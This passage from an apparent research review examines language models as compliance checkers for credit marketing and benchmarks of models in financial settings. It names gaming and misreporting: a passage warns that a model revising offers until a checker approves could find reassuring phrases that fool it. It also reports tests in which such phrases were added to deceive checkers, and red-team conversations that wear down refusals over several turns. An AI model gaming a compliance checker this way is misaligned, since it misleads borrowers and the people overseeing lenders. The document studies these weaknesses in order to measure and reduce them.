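The ban on unfair practices could apply to the system as a whole. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. A regulator might argue that running a chatbot without checking its figures is itself unfair, so it would not need to prove a case for each reply.

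The main objection is that a lender can't tell from these standards in advance how good its chatbot has to be. All systems that generate text make errors, as do call centre staff. If a chatbot misstates a fee in one reply in 500, the lender may learn whether that is unfair only when a regulator sues. Whether an advertisement is deceptive also usually depends on the impression it gives, but a chatbot gives each borrower a different text whose meaning depends on the question.

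The point about varied text is weaker, since salespeople have always worded their pitches differently and regulators have proved deception from the pattern. The uncertainty over an acceptable error rate is more serious, especially under the unfairness test, and is a good reason to prefer detailed rules where they exist. A missing APR is a breach at any error rate, and proving it doesn't require weighing benefits against injuries. The CFPB is also unlikely to bring an unfairness case against a whole system in the near term, because it has promised to avoid novel legal theories.

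### Why generated text is hard to audit

An auditor who reads a printed advertisement has read what every customer saw. Go Direct's claim about house prices, for instance, appeared in only three templates. A chatbot that holds 100,000 conversations a month produces a separate text in each one, so the auditor has to take a sample.

If a share p of conversations contains a violation, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain none is:

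(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of conversations contain a violation, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen conversations is about 5%. An auditor who reads 300 and finds no violations can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but a rate of 1% would still affect 1,000 of 100,000 borrowers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a violation.

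Random sampling also works badly when errors cluster. A chatbot might be wrong only about one store card, or only when the customer writes in Spanish, and a sample of 300 conversations would include very few of these cases. An auditor does better by first searching for replies that mention a rate, a payment or a fee, then sampling from those. Even then, the findings can go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model or the lender edits the chatbot's instructions.

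A lender needs a record of what its chatbot told a customer, because asking the same question again may produce a different reply. Suppose a customer complains that a chatbot promised her six months without interest. To investigate, the lender needs the whole conversation, since her question may have changed the meaning of the reply, and the screen as she saw it, including any link or small print. It also needs the version of the model, the instructions in force that day and the product terms supplied to the model. With those, it can tell whether the model left out a condition it was given or was never given the condition, two faults that need different fixes. The record of the account she later opened would show whether the advertised terms were available.

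US law doesn't clearly require lenders to keep all this. Section 1026.25 of Regulation Z requires creditors to keep evidence of compliance for two years, but not for its advertising rules. The MAP Rule on mortgage advertising, however, requires advertisers to keep copies of all "materially different" commercial communications for 24 months. That phrase is easy to apply to a campaign with three templates, but a model might write 10,000 replies that differ only in phrasing and ten that omit a fee, and the lender cannot tell which ones are materially different until it has checked them. Keeping everything is safest. Text is cheap to store, but conversations about debt are sensitive and the lender has to protect them.

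Records would make it possible to find and count violations, but someone would still have to judge the replies. The records would also cover only the lender's own systems. When a general-purpose chatbot misstates a lender's rates, the conversation is on the developer's servers, where neither the lender nor the FCA would normally see it.

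## Tests of language models as checkers of marketing copy

A lender that keeps every chatbot conversation must still check whether the replies broke a rule. A language model could do much of that work, and could also check offers before they go out. A useful checker must find most violations without flagging so many lawful offers that staff stop reading its reports. Researchers have tested checkers on bank emails, cryptoasset promotions, insurance calls and social media posts, and one vendor has tested them on car advertisements. Scores range from no better than chance to above 90%, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the tests count errors differently.

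### How a checker reaches a verdict

A checker selects the requirements that apply to a text, compares the text with each of them, and returns a verdict with a reason. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, give an example from Capital One, the US bank where they work. A draft offers a checking account with "no monthly maintenance fees for the first six months". One requirement is that if the bank waives a fee for a promotional period, the text must give the date when the fee takes effect. The checker has to pick this requirement out of several hundred, recognise that "first six months" implies a later fee, and look for the date. If the date is missing, the checker should report that so the marketer can add it.

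Recall alone is a poor measure because a checker that flags everything finds every violation. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of a checker's flags that are correct, or accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct.

### Capital One's search stage

The bank's list had 460 requirements, which staff had summarised in an average of 176 words each. Comparing an email with all of them would be slow, so the first stage narrows the list. A small model converts each email and each requirement into a series of numbers, which are similar for texts on related subjects. The program ranks the requirements by similarity to the email and passes the closest matches to the next stage.

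Purpura and colleagues used 680 marketing emails, 358 to train this model and 322 to test it. When the trained model passed 50 requirements to the second stage, it included 89% of those that applied (a recall of 0.89). Without the extra training, it had to pass along 88 to include 87%. The test emails had about ten applicable requirements each, so the trained model still missed roughly one per email, which the second stage then never checked.

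The true recall may be lower. The researchers had a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, decide which requirements applied to each email, but it considered only the 100 that the untrained search model had ranked highest. If an applicable requirement fell outside those 100, the test did not count it as missed.

### Training the verdict stage

The second stage decides whether a text breaks a given requirement. The researchers tested two small models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They had no large collection of real violations, so they used a language model to generate examples. It rewrote a compliant draft to break a single requirement, changing as little else as possible. In separate steps, it explained the violation and confirmed that it was there. It then removed the violation to produce a compliant draft about the same product in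 the same style. The test contained 2,162 violations and 2,162 compliant cases, so random guessing would score 0.50.

One study compared two ways of training a language model. In fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce reference answers. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the training compared their scores. Every version of GRPO rewarded answers in the correct format. Some also rewarded a correct verdict, and some rewarded written reasoning that resembled the reference explanation, as measured by the BLEU score, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share.

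| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Recall on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, verdict only | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning, with written reasoning | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning, rewarding the verdict | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning, rewarding both | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning, rewarding the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.74 |

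A checker gave better verdicts when training rewarded its answers for resembling a reference explanation, without directly rewarding correct verdicts. Purpura and colleagues suspect that this is because an explanation contains more information than a single "true" or "false". If answers are scored only on their verdicts and all eight are wrong, they get the same score, and the training has no basis for favoring any of them. Similarity to an explanation comes in degrees, so one wrong answer can still score higher than another. The reference explanation also describes how the text breaks or meets the requirement, so an answer that resembles it will often reach the same verdict.

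This is plausible, but the resemblance was slight, with the best model's BLEU score only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shared words are also a crude test of reasoning, since "the email states the date" and "the email never states the date" share most of their words but contradict each other. The result is a reason to reward models for more than the verdict, but it doesn't show that the model's stated reasons were sound.

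The table also makes the comparison with fine-tuning look clearer than it is. When the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model had to write out its reasoning, only 37% of its answers were in the required format. The researchers counted every unreadable answer as "no violation", so some of the model's missed violations may be formatting failures. A lender would be wise to send unreadable answers to a person.

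The smaller model's results show why recall can mislead. With the reward for reasoning, it had a recall of 0.92 but an accuracy of 0.50. On a balanced test, this means it flagged about 92% of the violations and about 92% of the compliant drafts.

### What the two stages would achieve together

If the two stages make their mistakes independently, the share of violations that the whole system finds is the product of the two recalls:

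0.89 × 0.74 ≈ 0.66

A lender would then miss about a third of its violations. This estimate is only illustrative, because nobody measured the combined system. The search figure is based on applicable requirements in one set of emails, while the verdict figure is based on violations of 267 requirements that a language model planted in other drafts. Planted violations may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The two stages' mistakes may also not be independent. If both stages fail on the same difficult requirements, the combined recall would be somewhat above 0.66. Models of 1 and 3 billion parameters are also tiny by current standards, and Purpura and colleagues expect larger ones to gain more from this training.

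False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. On a balanced test, the best model had an accuracy of 0.67 and a recall of 0.74, which means it flagged about 41% of the compliant cases. At that rate, a fully compliant email checked against 50 requirements would get about 20 false flags. The real number could be quite different, because most of the 50 would not apply to the email and the test used only relevant requirements. Still, a checker with a similar false alarm rate would not save compliance staff much time. The researchers intend people to supervise the tool.

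### Does the checker use the rule?

A checker can score well without applying any rule if the violations in a test sound bad. To find out how common this is, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, deleted the rule from the input and reran the checkers. They measured the chance that a checker rates a random violation as worse than a random compliant case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A checker they built from a model's internal activity scored 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from an unrelated field.

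Commercial and open checkers had the same weakness. Many never receive the rule. One checker that does receive it could identify the governing clause by its position in the list more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the same conduct, the checker changed its verdict in only 7% of cases.

This fault is serious for credit offers because the same words can be lawful for one product and unlawful for another. A checker that reacts only to the words "no closing costs" will misjudge either ordinary US mortgages or home equity lines, because the phrase triggers disclosures only for home equity lines. It may also keep giving the old answer after the law changes, as British law did in November 2026.

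Sadhu and colleagues then built a test that a checker can pass only by combining the rule with the facts. Each set has two rules and two scenarios, and each scenario meets one rule and breaks the other. For example, one rule might require a firm to delete records within 90 days and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. A firm that deletes records at 60 days meets the first rule and breaks the second, and a firm that deletes them at 120 days does the reverse.

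A small language model scored 0.51, about the same as guessing, when it had to answer with a single word. When it could reason step by step first, it scored 0.85 and got all four combinations right in about three-quarters of the sets, compared with the one in sixteen expected from guessing. The researchers tested step-by-step reasoning on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the difference is large enough to take seriously, and it is consistent with Capital One's finding that written reasoning helped the larger of its two models.

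### Legal text improves the explanation more than the verdict

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as checkers with and without the full text of the law. It used 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands, of which 592 were labelled advertisements, 127 were hidden advertisements and 424 were ordinary posts. The researchers removed labels such as "#ad" and asked three inexpensive models whether each post was advertising, and why. The models received the names of the Dutch advertising codes, the full text of the codes, or the full text with official explanations.

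The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model reached 0.93. A simple statistical program that counts words and phrases reached 0.88, so a large part of the task was recognising the language of advertising. Adding the codes made little difference to detection. For one model, gpt-5-nano, the longest version reduced recall from 0.91 to 0.86. On 95 posts that had divided or puzzled the human experts, F1 fell by more than ten percentage points.

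The explanations did improve when the models had the text. Two assistants trained in the relevant law rated their helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rose from about 3.3 to above 4. The share of explanations that cited no provision fell from around 80% to under 6%. A lender that judged its checker by its explanations would therefore think it had improved a good deal, even though its verdicts were about as reliable as before. A senior legal scholar who read four of the explanations closely compared them to the work of a rather weak first-year law student. The models often chose irrelevant articles or skipped conditions in the definition of advertising.

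These were small models from 2025, and they had probably learned what advertising looks like before they were given the Dutch codes. Supplying the text of a rule should matter more when the rule is internal to a lender or changed last month, because no model could have learned it from older text.

### Reassuring phrases and the Consumer Duty

General duties, which Britain now relies on more heavily, should be the hardest rules to check. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested two of them with Principle-Bench, a set of 168 invented scenarios about promotions for cryptoassets. Some test the investment rulebook's requirement that promotions be "fair, clear and not misleading", which closely resembles the rule for credit. The others test the Consumer Duty. The set has 100 ordinary scenarios, 30 paraphrases, 10 borderline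 cases and 28 in which Sarkar tried to mislead the checker.

In those 28 cases, the promotion keeps its substance but gains at least three phrases associated with the opposite verdict. For example, a promotion that breaches the Consumer Duty might gain the sentence "Client can absorb a total loss". The main checker was gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters.

| | "Fair, clear and not misleading" | Consumer Duty |
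|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary promotions | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, with misleading phrases added | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Agreement with a second model (kappa), ordinary | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Agreement with a second model (kappa), phrases added | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The duty to present risks and benefits fairly can largely be checked from a promotion's text. The duty to deliver a good outcome is harder to check this way because the outcome depends partly on the customer. The checker accepted "Client can absorb a total loss", a claim about the customer that the text cannot prove. The equivalent in a credit offer would be "we have confirmed that you can afford this loan", which could be written without any such check having been made. A language model that revises its offers until a checker approves them could well discover such sentences without anyone intending it.

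The test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because Sarkar gave the checker a list of example phrases for compliant and non-compliant promotions, then took the added phrases from that list. Sarkar had in effect instructed the checker to treat these phrases as signs of compliance. A marketer who had never seen the list would find this weakness harder to exploit, but long lists of approved examples are clearly risky.

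The samples are small because the 28 scenarios cover both duties. The accuracies of 0.27 and 0.92 correspond to 4 correct out of 15 and 12 out of 13. With 4 out of 15, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 0.11 to 0.52. That whole range is well below 0.74, so the fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The labels are a greater weakness. Sarkar fixed the marking criteria publicly before scoring anything, which is good practice, but the correct answer for each scenario was the verdict that gpt-oss:120b had been told to write towards. No outside expert checked the labels. The same model also judged the scenarios, which may have made the ordinary ones easier for it. So the 0.96 shows that a checker can recover the intended answer in artificial cases, but the FCA might not agree with all of those answers.

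### Can a lender trust the checker's confidence?

A checker can give a probability that a promotion complies, and a lender could have staff read only the doubtful ones. For this to work, the probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of promotions given a 90% chance of complying do comply. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping promotions by stated probability, finding the gap in each group between that probability and the share that complied, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

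Sarkar's checker was off by 22 to 27 percentage points on average. He then used 20 scenarios with known answers to fit a curve that converts the raw scores into more realistic probabilities. This reduced the average error to about 4 points for "fair, clear and not misleading" and about 10 for the Consumer Duty. Any lender with a few dozen reviewed offers could make this correction. But Sarkar fitted the curve to ordinary promotions, so it may not work for those with misleading phrases added.

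The checker's ranking score for the Consumer Duty was 0.98, surprisingly high given its accuracy of 0.74. It nearly always rated compliant promotions above non-compliant ones, so many of its errors on ordinary promotions must have come from the cutoff it used to separate the two. A lender could reduce these errors by changing the cutoff, without needing a better model.

The table's last two rows use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

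κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Sarkar compared gpt-oss:120b with kimi-k2.6, a model from another developer, and their kappa was 0.16 on the Consumer Duty scenarios with phrases added. Kappa is 0 when two checkers agree only as often as expected by chance. If each passes half of all promotions, a kappa of 0.16 means they agree 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sarkar concluded that the weakness lies in the models and not in the scenarios. Low agreement doesn't establish that, because the checkers would disagree if the phrases misled only one of them or if the scenarios were ambiguous. High agreement wouldn't prove accuracy either, since two models can share a mistake. A lender could still treat disagreement as a warning and have a person read any offer on which two checkers differ.

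### Specialised checkers and larger models

Several teams have trained small checkers, each for a single field, and compared them with much larger general models. The most ambitious for finance is FinGuard, which Dou, Zhu and colleagues built at Alibaba from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents (*FinGuard*, 2026). A language model extracted prohibited conduct from the documents, a program grouped it, and three senior experts revised the result into 11 categories with 35 subcategories. One subcategory, "Misleading Marketing", covers false promotion and hidden risks.

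The test set, FinGuard-Bench, has 1,020 pairs of a user's question and a model's reply. Three experts checked the labels that the researchers' software had assigned. They initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels, revised 108 after discussion and discarded 30 pairs they could not settle. Labels checked this way are much better evidence than one author's labels, though experts who start from a proposed answer may be inclined to accept it.

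The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 496,000 labelled examples. They then trained it both to write questions that were meant to be lawful or unlawful and to classify them. The reward for writing was highest when the model classified the questions correctly half the time, which pushed it towards borderline questions.

| Checker | F1 on questions | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
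| FinGuard (8 billion parameters) | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| The untrained model FinGuard started from | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| A program that flags everything (calculated) | 84.3 | 47.2 |

The last row follows from the share of unlawful items. Since 72.9% of the questions are unlawful, a program that flags every question has a precision of 0.729, perfect recall and an F1 of 84.3. That is higher than GPT-5.1's score, so the scores on questions are weak evidence of the larger models' ability. The second column is more informative because only 30.9% of the replies are unlawful, and checking replies is also closer to checking a lender's chatbot. FinGuard has a large lead there, but it had an advantage because its training data and the test came from the same process, while the general models had only the definitions.

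Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents from institutions that were new to it. F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6 without any new human labels. All 100 test questions were unlawful, so F1 depended only on recall, and the scores correspond to finding 52 of the questions before the adaptation and 88 after. The improvement is impressive, but the test could not detect an increase in false alarms.

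Newer general models have done better on a task closer to the work of a lender's call centre. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 318 customer service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance, in which the agent sometimes broke the company's guidelines. For every turn, the checker had to identify the relevant guideline and decide whether the agent had followed it. These are the results for insurance, in per cent.

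| Checker | Compliant turns fully correct | Violations found | Whole conversations fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 95.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 28.8 |
| Specialised 8-billion-parameter model | 89.1 | 86.6 | 39.4 |

The scores in the last column are low because a single error makes the whole conversation count as wrong, and the insurance conversations averaged nearly 18 turns. A checker that is right on 93% of turns would get all 18 right only about 27% of the time. The researchers also kept only violations that an automatic judge had missed, so ordinary violations should be easier to catch. However, Sadhu and colleagues found that a program using word frequencies, with no access to the guidelines, reached a ranking score of 0.88 on this collection, so some of the success may come from telltale wording.

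The specialised model was trained only on airline conversations but still beat GPT-5 at finding insurance violations. Gemini 3 Pro beat both, so a small specialised checker is not always the better choice, even if it is cheaper to run.

Yang and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors by hand. The most common was matching a turn with the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of errors on compliant turns and 70% of missed violations. On a compliant turn this can be harmless, because the verdict may still be right. When the agent has broken a rule, the checker compares the reply with a different guideline, which the reply satisfies, and passes it. GPT-5 also sometimes required exact wording where a guideline allowed paraphrase, and accepted loose equivalents where it did not. Both errors would matter in checking credit advertising, because Regulation Z requires the term "annual percentage rate"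 or "APR" but lets a lender describe a downpayment in almost any clear words.

### A vendor's test on real car advertisements

ComplyAuto's *AI Compliance Benchmark Report* (2026) describes the test closest to credit advertising. The company ran real dealers' advertisements from 17 US states through Guardian, the checker it sells, and through GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at their highest reasoning settings. A compliance reviewer labelled every finding and judged 93% of Guardian's flags to be correct, against 52% for GPT-5.5 and 34% for Claude Opus 4.8. Guardian found 4.4 real problems per advertisement, GPT-5.5 found 1.7 and Claude found 1.3.

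The comparison was uneven because Guardian read the live web page, including text behind tabs and pop-ups, while the other two received only screenshots and generic instructions. The screenshots left out disclosures behind a click. ComplyAuto doesn't give the number of advertisements, and it did not measure recall because nobody compiled a full list of the violations. It also describes some of the models' false alarms as technically true but trivial, and a court might count those as violations.

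A reviewer who knows the trade rejected 48% of GPT-5.5's flags and 66% of Claude's as false alarms. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.5 raised about 3.3 flags per advertisement, of which 1.6 were false. A person can sort through that many for one advertisement, but not for each of 150,000 personalised messages. ComplyAuto attributes some of the errors to the models' lack of information about recent regulatory guidance and accepted practice among dealers. A lender could supply much of that information in the prompt, and a fair test would have included it.

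### Are detailed rules easier to check than general duties?

Some evidence suggests that models can remove a banned type of word more easily than a false impression. In *R^3*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent had models rewrite video advertisements that the company's platform had rejected. The platform's automatic detector then judged the new versions. When the original fault was a superlative, such as calling a product the best, 97% of Gemini 3 Flash's rewrites passed, compared with 66% when it was misleading exaggeration. The researchers also trained a smaller model with the detector's verdict as its main reward, and its pass rates were 99% for superlatives and 76% for misleading exaggeration. The test measures rewriting more than checking, and some of the failures may be the detector's mistakes.

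The mix of questions could account for the whole gap between FinGuard's best F1 score, 96.3 on data security, and its worst, 82.1 on corruption. Dou and colleagues suggest that clear procedural rules are easier than those that require judgement about intent. But 95.5% of the data security questions were unlawful, against 61.0% of those on corruption, so flagging everything would have scored about 97.7 and 75.8.

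The checker in Principle-Bench scored 0.96 on the general duty to be "fair, clear and not misleading", so general wording alone does not make a rule too hard for a model to check. In Sadhu and colleagues' test, every rule was a precise numerical threshold, yet models that answered immediately did no better than chance. Fixed code can easily check detailed rules once someone has extracted the numbers. A language model may need to work through the comparison in writing, and even then it can apply the wrong rule.

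Whether the text contains the relevant facts seems to matter at least as much as how the rule is worded. A detailed rule covers whether the APR is correct and a general duty covers whether the customer can afford the loan, but checking either requires facts from outside the text.

Experts disagree about how general duties apply, a disadvantage that a better model won't remove. In the influencer study, the models did worst on the posts that had also divided the experts, and some of those "errors" may be defensible readings. FinGuard's experts discarded the 30 pairs they could not settle, which makes the scores cleaner but removes the sort of case on which a compliance officer would most want a second opinion.

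## Tests of what language models themselves say in financial settings

A lender depends less on its checker if the model that writes its offers rarely breaks a rule. A direct test would give a model a loan's terms and an ordinary marketing request, then have lawyers score the copy against the advertising rules. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for credit, deposit accounts or investments. The nearest published tests measure whether models refuse to help with financial crime, follow a bank's written policy, or correctly calculate amounts that the law defines.

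### What a direct test would involve

For the $12,000 loan from which the lender keeps a 3% fee, a tester would give the model the amount, interest rate, fee and term, and ask for a short advertisement that leads with the monthly payment. Two lawyers who did not know which model wrote the copy would check it against section 1026.24 of Regulation Z. They would check that it states the 48-month term and gives the APR as 16.7%, not the 15% interest rate, and decide whether anything else in it is misleading.

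The test would also need requests that a careless writer would get wrong, such as one for an ordinary mortgage ad that says "no closing costs" and another for a home equity line ad that says the same. Some requests should trigger no disclosures, to catch models that add small print to everything. Others should leave out the fee, which the model should then ask for. The testers would have to run each request many times, because a model's output varies. *Advertising in AI systems*, a 2025 paper, describes the same difficulty for regulators, who have no settled way to verify disclosures when each user sees different text. Human copywriters should get the same requests for comparison, since the enforcement record gives no error rate for people.

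A test like this would not be very expensive. Fifty requests with 20 drafts each make 1,000 drafts, and if two lawyers each spent five minutes on every draft, they would need about 170 hours in total. Lenders may well have run such tests privately, but they have little reason to publish their own systems' violations.

Other tests cover the calculations. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) scores models on US tax and benefit amounts for 100 households. On 30 September 2026, the best of 46 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, got 95.0% of the amounts exactly right, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 93.7%. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) is closer to lending. It has 1,800 questions based on 27 real US credit card agreements, which would also be useful for building a direct test. Neither test involves writing an advertisement, and a model that calculates an APR perfectly could still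 leave it out of the copy.

### Benchmarks that test refusal

Much of the published work on compliance in finance tests how models respond to people with bad intentions. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest benchmark of this kind, CNFinBench, which has 29 subtasks. Twenty-six contain a total of 11,947 single questions on subjects from credit scoring to fraud detection. The other three contain 321 four-turn conversations in which a second model plays an attacker who keeps pressing after the first reply.

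The researchers tested 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Three language models graded the open-ended answers, and their grades agreed fairly well with those of human experts (kappa 0.74). In the conversations, each model started with 100 points and lost points for each violation, and more for severe ones. The table gives scores out of 100 on three of the subtasks.

| Model | Answering questions on financial law | Refusing a single harmful request | Holding out for four turns |
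|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 98.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.2 | 82.7 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 37.6 |
| ICE-INTERN-full-7B | 10.0 | 90.8 | 55.1 |

ICE-INTERN-full-7B, a small model trained for finance, scored zero on judging borrowers' credit risk and on planning a series of steps, but it scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on refusing harmful requests. This is probably because garbled or empty answers don't help criminals. A model can therefore get a high refusal score even if lenders couldn't use it.

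GPT-5 refused almost every harmful request but earned only about half the marks on financial law. Ding and colleagues found that, in these answers, models were generally more reliable at using the right terms than at stating what the law requires. A credit offer with the same problem would mention "APR" and "representative example" without meeting the requirements for either.

The low scores should be read with some caution. The law questions cover Chinese rules. The researchers also capped single answers at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which may have cut off models that reason at length before they answer. The published results list identical scores for all 22 models on basic financial knowledge and on reading company reports, which must be a copying error.

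Refusals can weaken quickly over a conversation. In CNFinBench's conversations about misuse of a company's systems, the average number of violations per reply rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth. Borrowers also press for simple answers, though they are not attackers. Someone who asks three times for "just the monthly payment" might get a reply with fewer disclosures each time. Tests of lenders' chatbots should measure this, since CNFinBench did not.

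*FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse requests in English and Chinese across 14 categories of financial crime and ethical violation, drawn from real cases. Both general and finance-specialised models complied with some hostile prompts, more readily in Chinese. Protective instructions in the prompt had limited effect against subtle manipulation. The gap between the languages suggests that a US lender whose chatbot also answers in Spanish should test its Spanish replies separately.

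### Weighing how serious a failure is

Most refusal tests count failures without regard to the harm each could do. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, proposed a score that takes severity into account. Their benchmark, FinRedTeamBench, has 989 hostile prompts in seven areas of risk. Three language models judge each reply and label it a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with some lawful general information) or harmful. The core of the score for one reply is:

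score = α × S − (1 − α) × H × w × (1 − γ × D)

Here S is the share of judges who chose "safe alternative" and H is the share who chose "harmful". The severity w is the average rating from the judges who found harm, each of whom gave 1/3, 2/3 or 1. D is the share who saw a legal or ethical disclaimer in the reply. The constants α and γ set how much safe alternatives and disclaimers count, and a further deduction applies when the judges disagree.

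If α and γ are both 0.5 and the judges are unanimous, a safe alternative scores 0.5, a plain refusal scores 0, and a harmful reply of the highest severity scores −0.5, or −0.25 with a disclaimer. Using this scoring, Dimino and colleagues found that longer hostile conversations and settings that make a model's output more random led to more frequent and more severe failures.

Severity weights would suit credit offers well, because a simple count treats all errors as equal. Advertising a 16.7% APR as 15% can cost a borrower money, while slightly small type on an otherwise clear page probably will not. The discount for disclaimers would be a mistake. "Terms apply" does not legally make up for a missing APR, and the FTC's cases against car dealers were largely about offers with unreadable disclaimers.

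### Why refusing differs from disclosing

To refuse well, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful. A marketer's request for "a headline for our $334-a-month loan" is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. It has to write the headline, identify the triggering term in it, work out which disclosures that term requires, and find or ask for the figures. A filter that screens incoming requests would miss the need for disclosure, because that need comes from the text the model writes.

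A model also passes a refusal test if it provides no information, but in credit advertising, leaving out information is the violation. Refusing the marketer's request altogether is a different failure, because the lender gets no advertisement.

The two abilities overlap when the request asks for a falsehood. A model that is good at refusing might decline to write that a company's "records" show a 22% rise in a house's value when the company has no such records. It would be less likely to object to "No Application or Processing Fee", because nothing in that request reveals that the claim is false.

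Researchers who build customer-service tests already separate refusing from acting. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) distinguishes resisting a fraudulent caller from completing a genuine customer's request. *PolicyGuide* (2026) sorts the tasks of an existing test into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act correctly. Disclosure is part of acting correctly, but an agent can complete a loan application and leave the bank's records correct while still having described the loan unlawfully.

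### Following a bank's written policy

Tests of whether models follow a policy resemble credit advertising more closely, because most of the customers are honest and the operator sets the rules. The most relevant test is in *The Harness Is the Model* by Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank. He built a simulated bank with a 1,746-word manual, much of which paraphrases European law on consumer credit, payments and data protection. He tested four mid-sized models that a bank could run on its own computers. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five software set-ups, for a total of 3,120 conversations.

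Fixed code scored every conversation based on the model's actions and messages. It counted violations separately from over-refusals, in which the model failed to do something the manual required. The models handled 87.3% to 92.1% of cases correctly, depending on the set-up.

Under one of the bank's rules, the model may not start a loan application until the customer has stated the correct APR for that product. This rule is stricter than European law. The table compares results on this and four other groups of rules when the whole manual was in the prompt and when the model had to search for the relevant section.

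| Rule in the manual | Correct with the manual in the prompt | Correct with the manual available by search |
|---|---|---|
| No loan application until the customer states the correct APR | 100% | 88% |
| No new credit for customers in financial difficulty; refer them for help | 100% | 84% |
| No marketing to customers who have objected; a form for business address changes | 100% | 94% |
| Withdrawal from a credit agreement only within 14 days | 67% | 71% |
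| Fee refunds only up to a limit | 88% | 88% |

With the manual in the prompt, even these modest models followed the APR rule every time. This is encouraging for lenders, because the advertising rules for any one product would fit easily in a prompt. When the models had to search the manual, they sometimes failed to find the right section, and violations were more common in those conversations (17.1%, against 10.3% when they found it). However, the APR rule is easier to follow than a disclosure rule, which requires the model to give a figure the customer hasn't asked for in the middle of a sales pitch. To follow the APR rule, the model only has to compare the customer's figure with the correct one before it acts.

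Most failures on the withdrawal rule came from miscounting days. Huyut had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and he expects stronger models might avoid these errors. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each action, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% and over-refusals did not rise. The review did not reduce violations of the withdrawal rule, presumably because the reviewer also miscounted the days.

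In half the cases, Huyut also added some commercial pressure. The customer was in a hurry and threatened to leave, and Huyut's prompt included a statement that the bank judged the model on customer satisfaction and sales. The violation rate rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A lender's marketing prompt would probably contain more pressure.

The set-up mattered more for some models than for others. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models with a reviewer (93.6% correct) and last when it had to search the manual (82.1%), while another model scored about the same in every set-up. A lender should test the whole system it plans to use, because a model's published score may come from quite different software.

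### From τ-bench to τ-Banking

The best-known tests of this kind began in June 2024, when Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released τ-bench. A model plays the customer, and the agent has to solve the customer's problem while following a written policy. The best agents of the time succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and on only about 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. Those scores are now out of date, and some of them were never reliable. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

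The banking version, τ-Banking, is much harder. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) wrote 97 tasks for a fictional financial company with 698 internal documents on its products and procedures. An average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten actions, such as cancelling a card. In March 2026 the best system completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. No system completed more than 13.4% of them in all four of four attempts. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents each task needed, the best one still completed only 39.7%, so poor searching explains only part of the failures.

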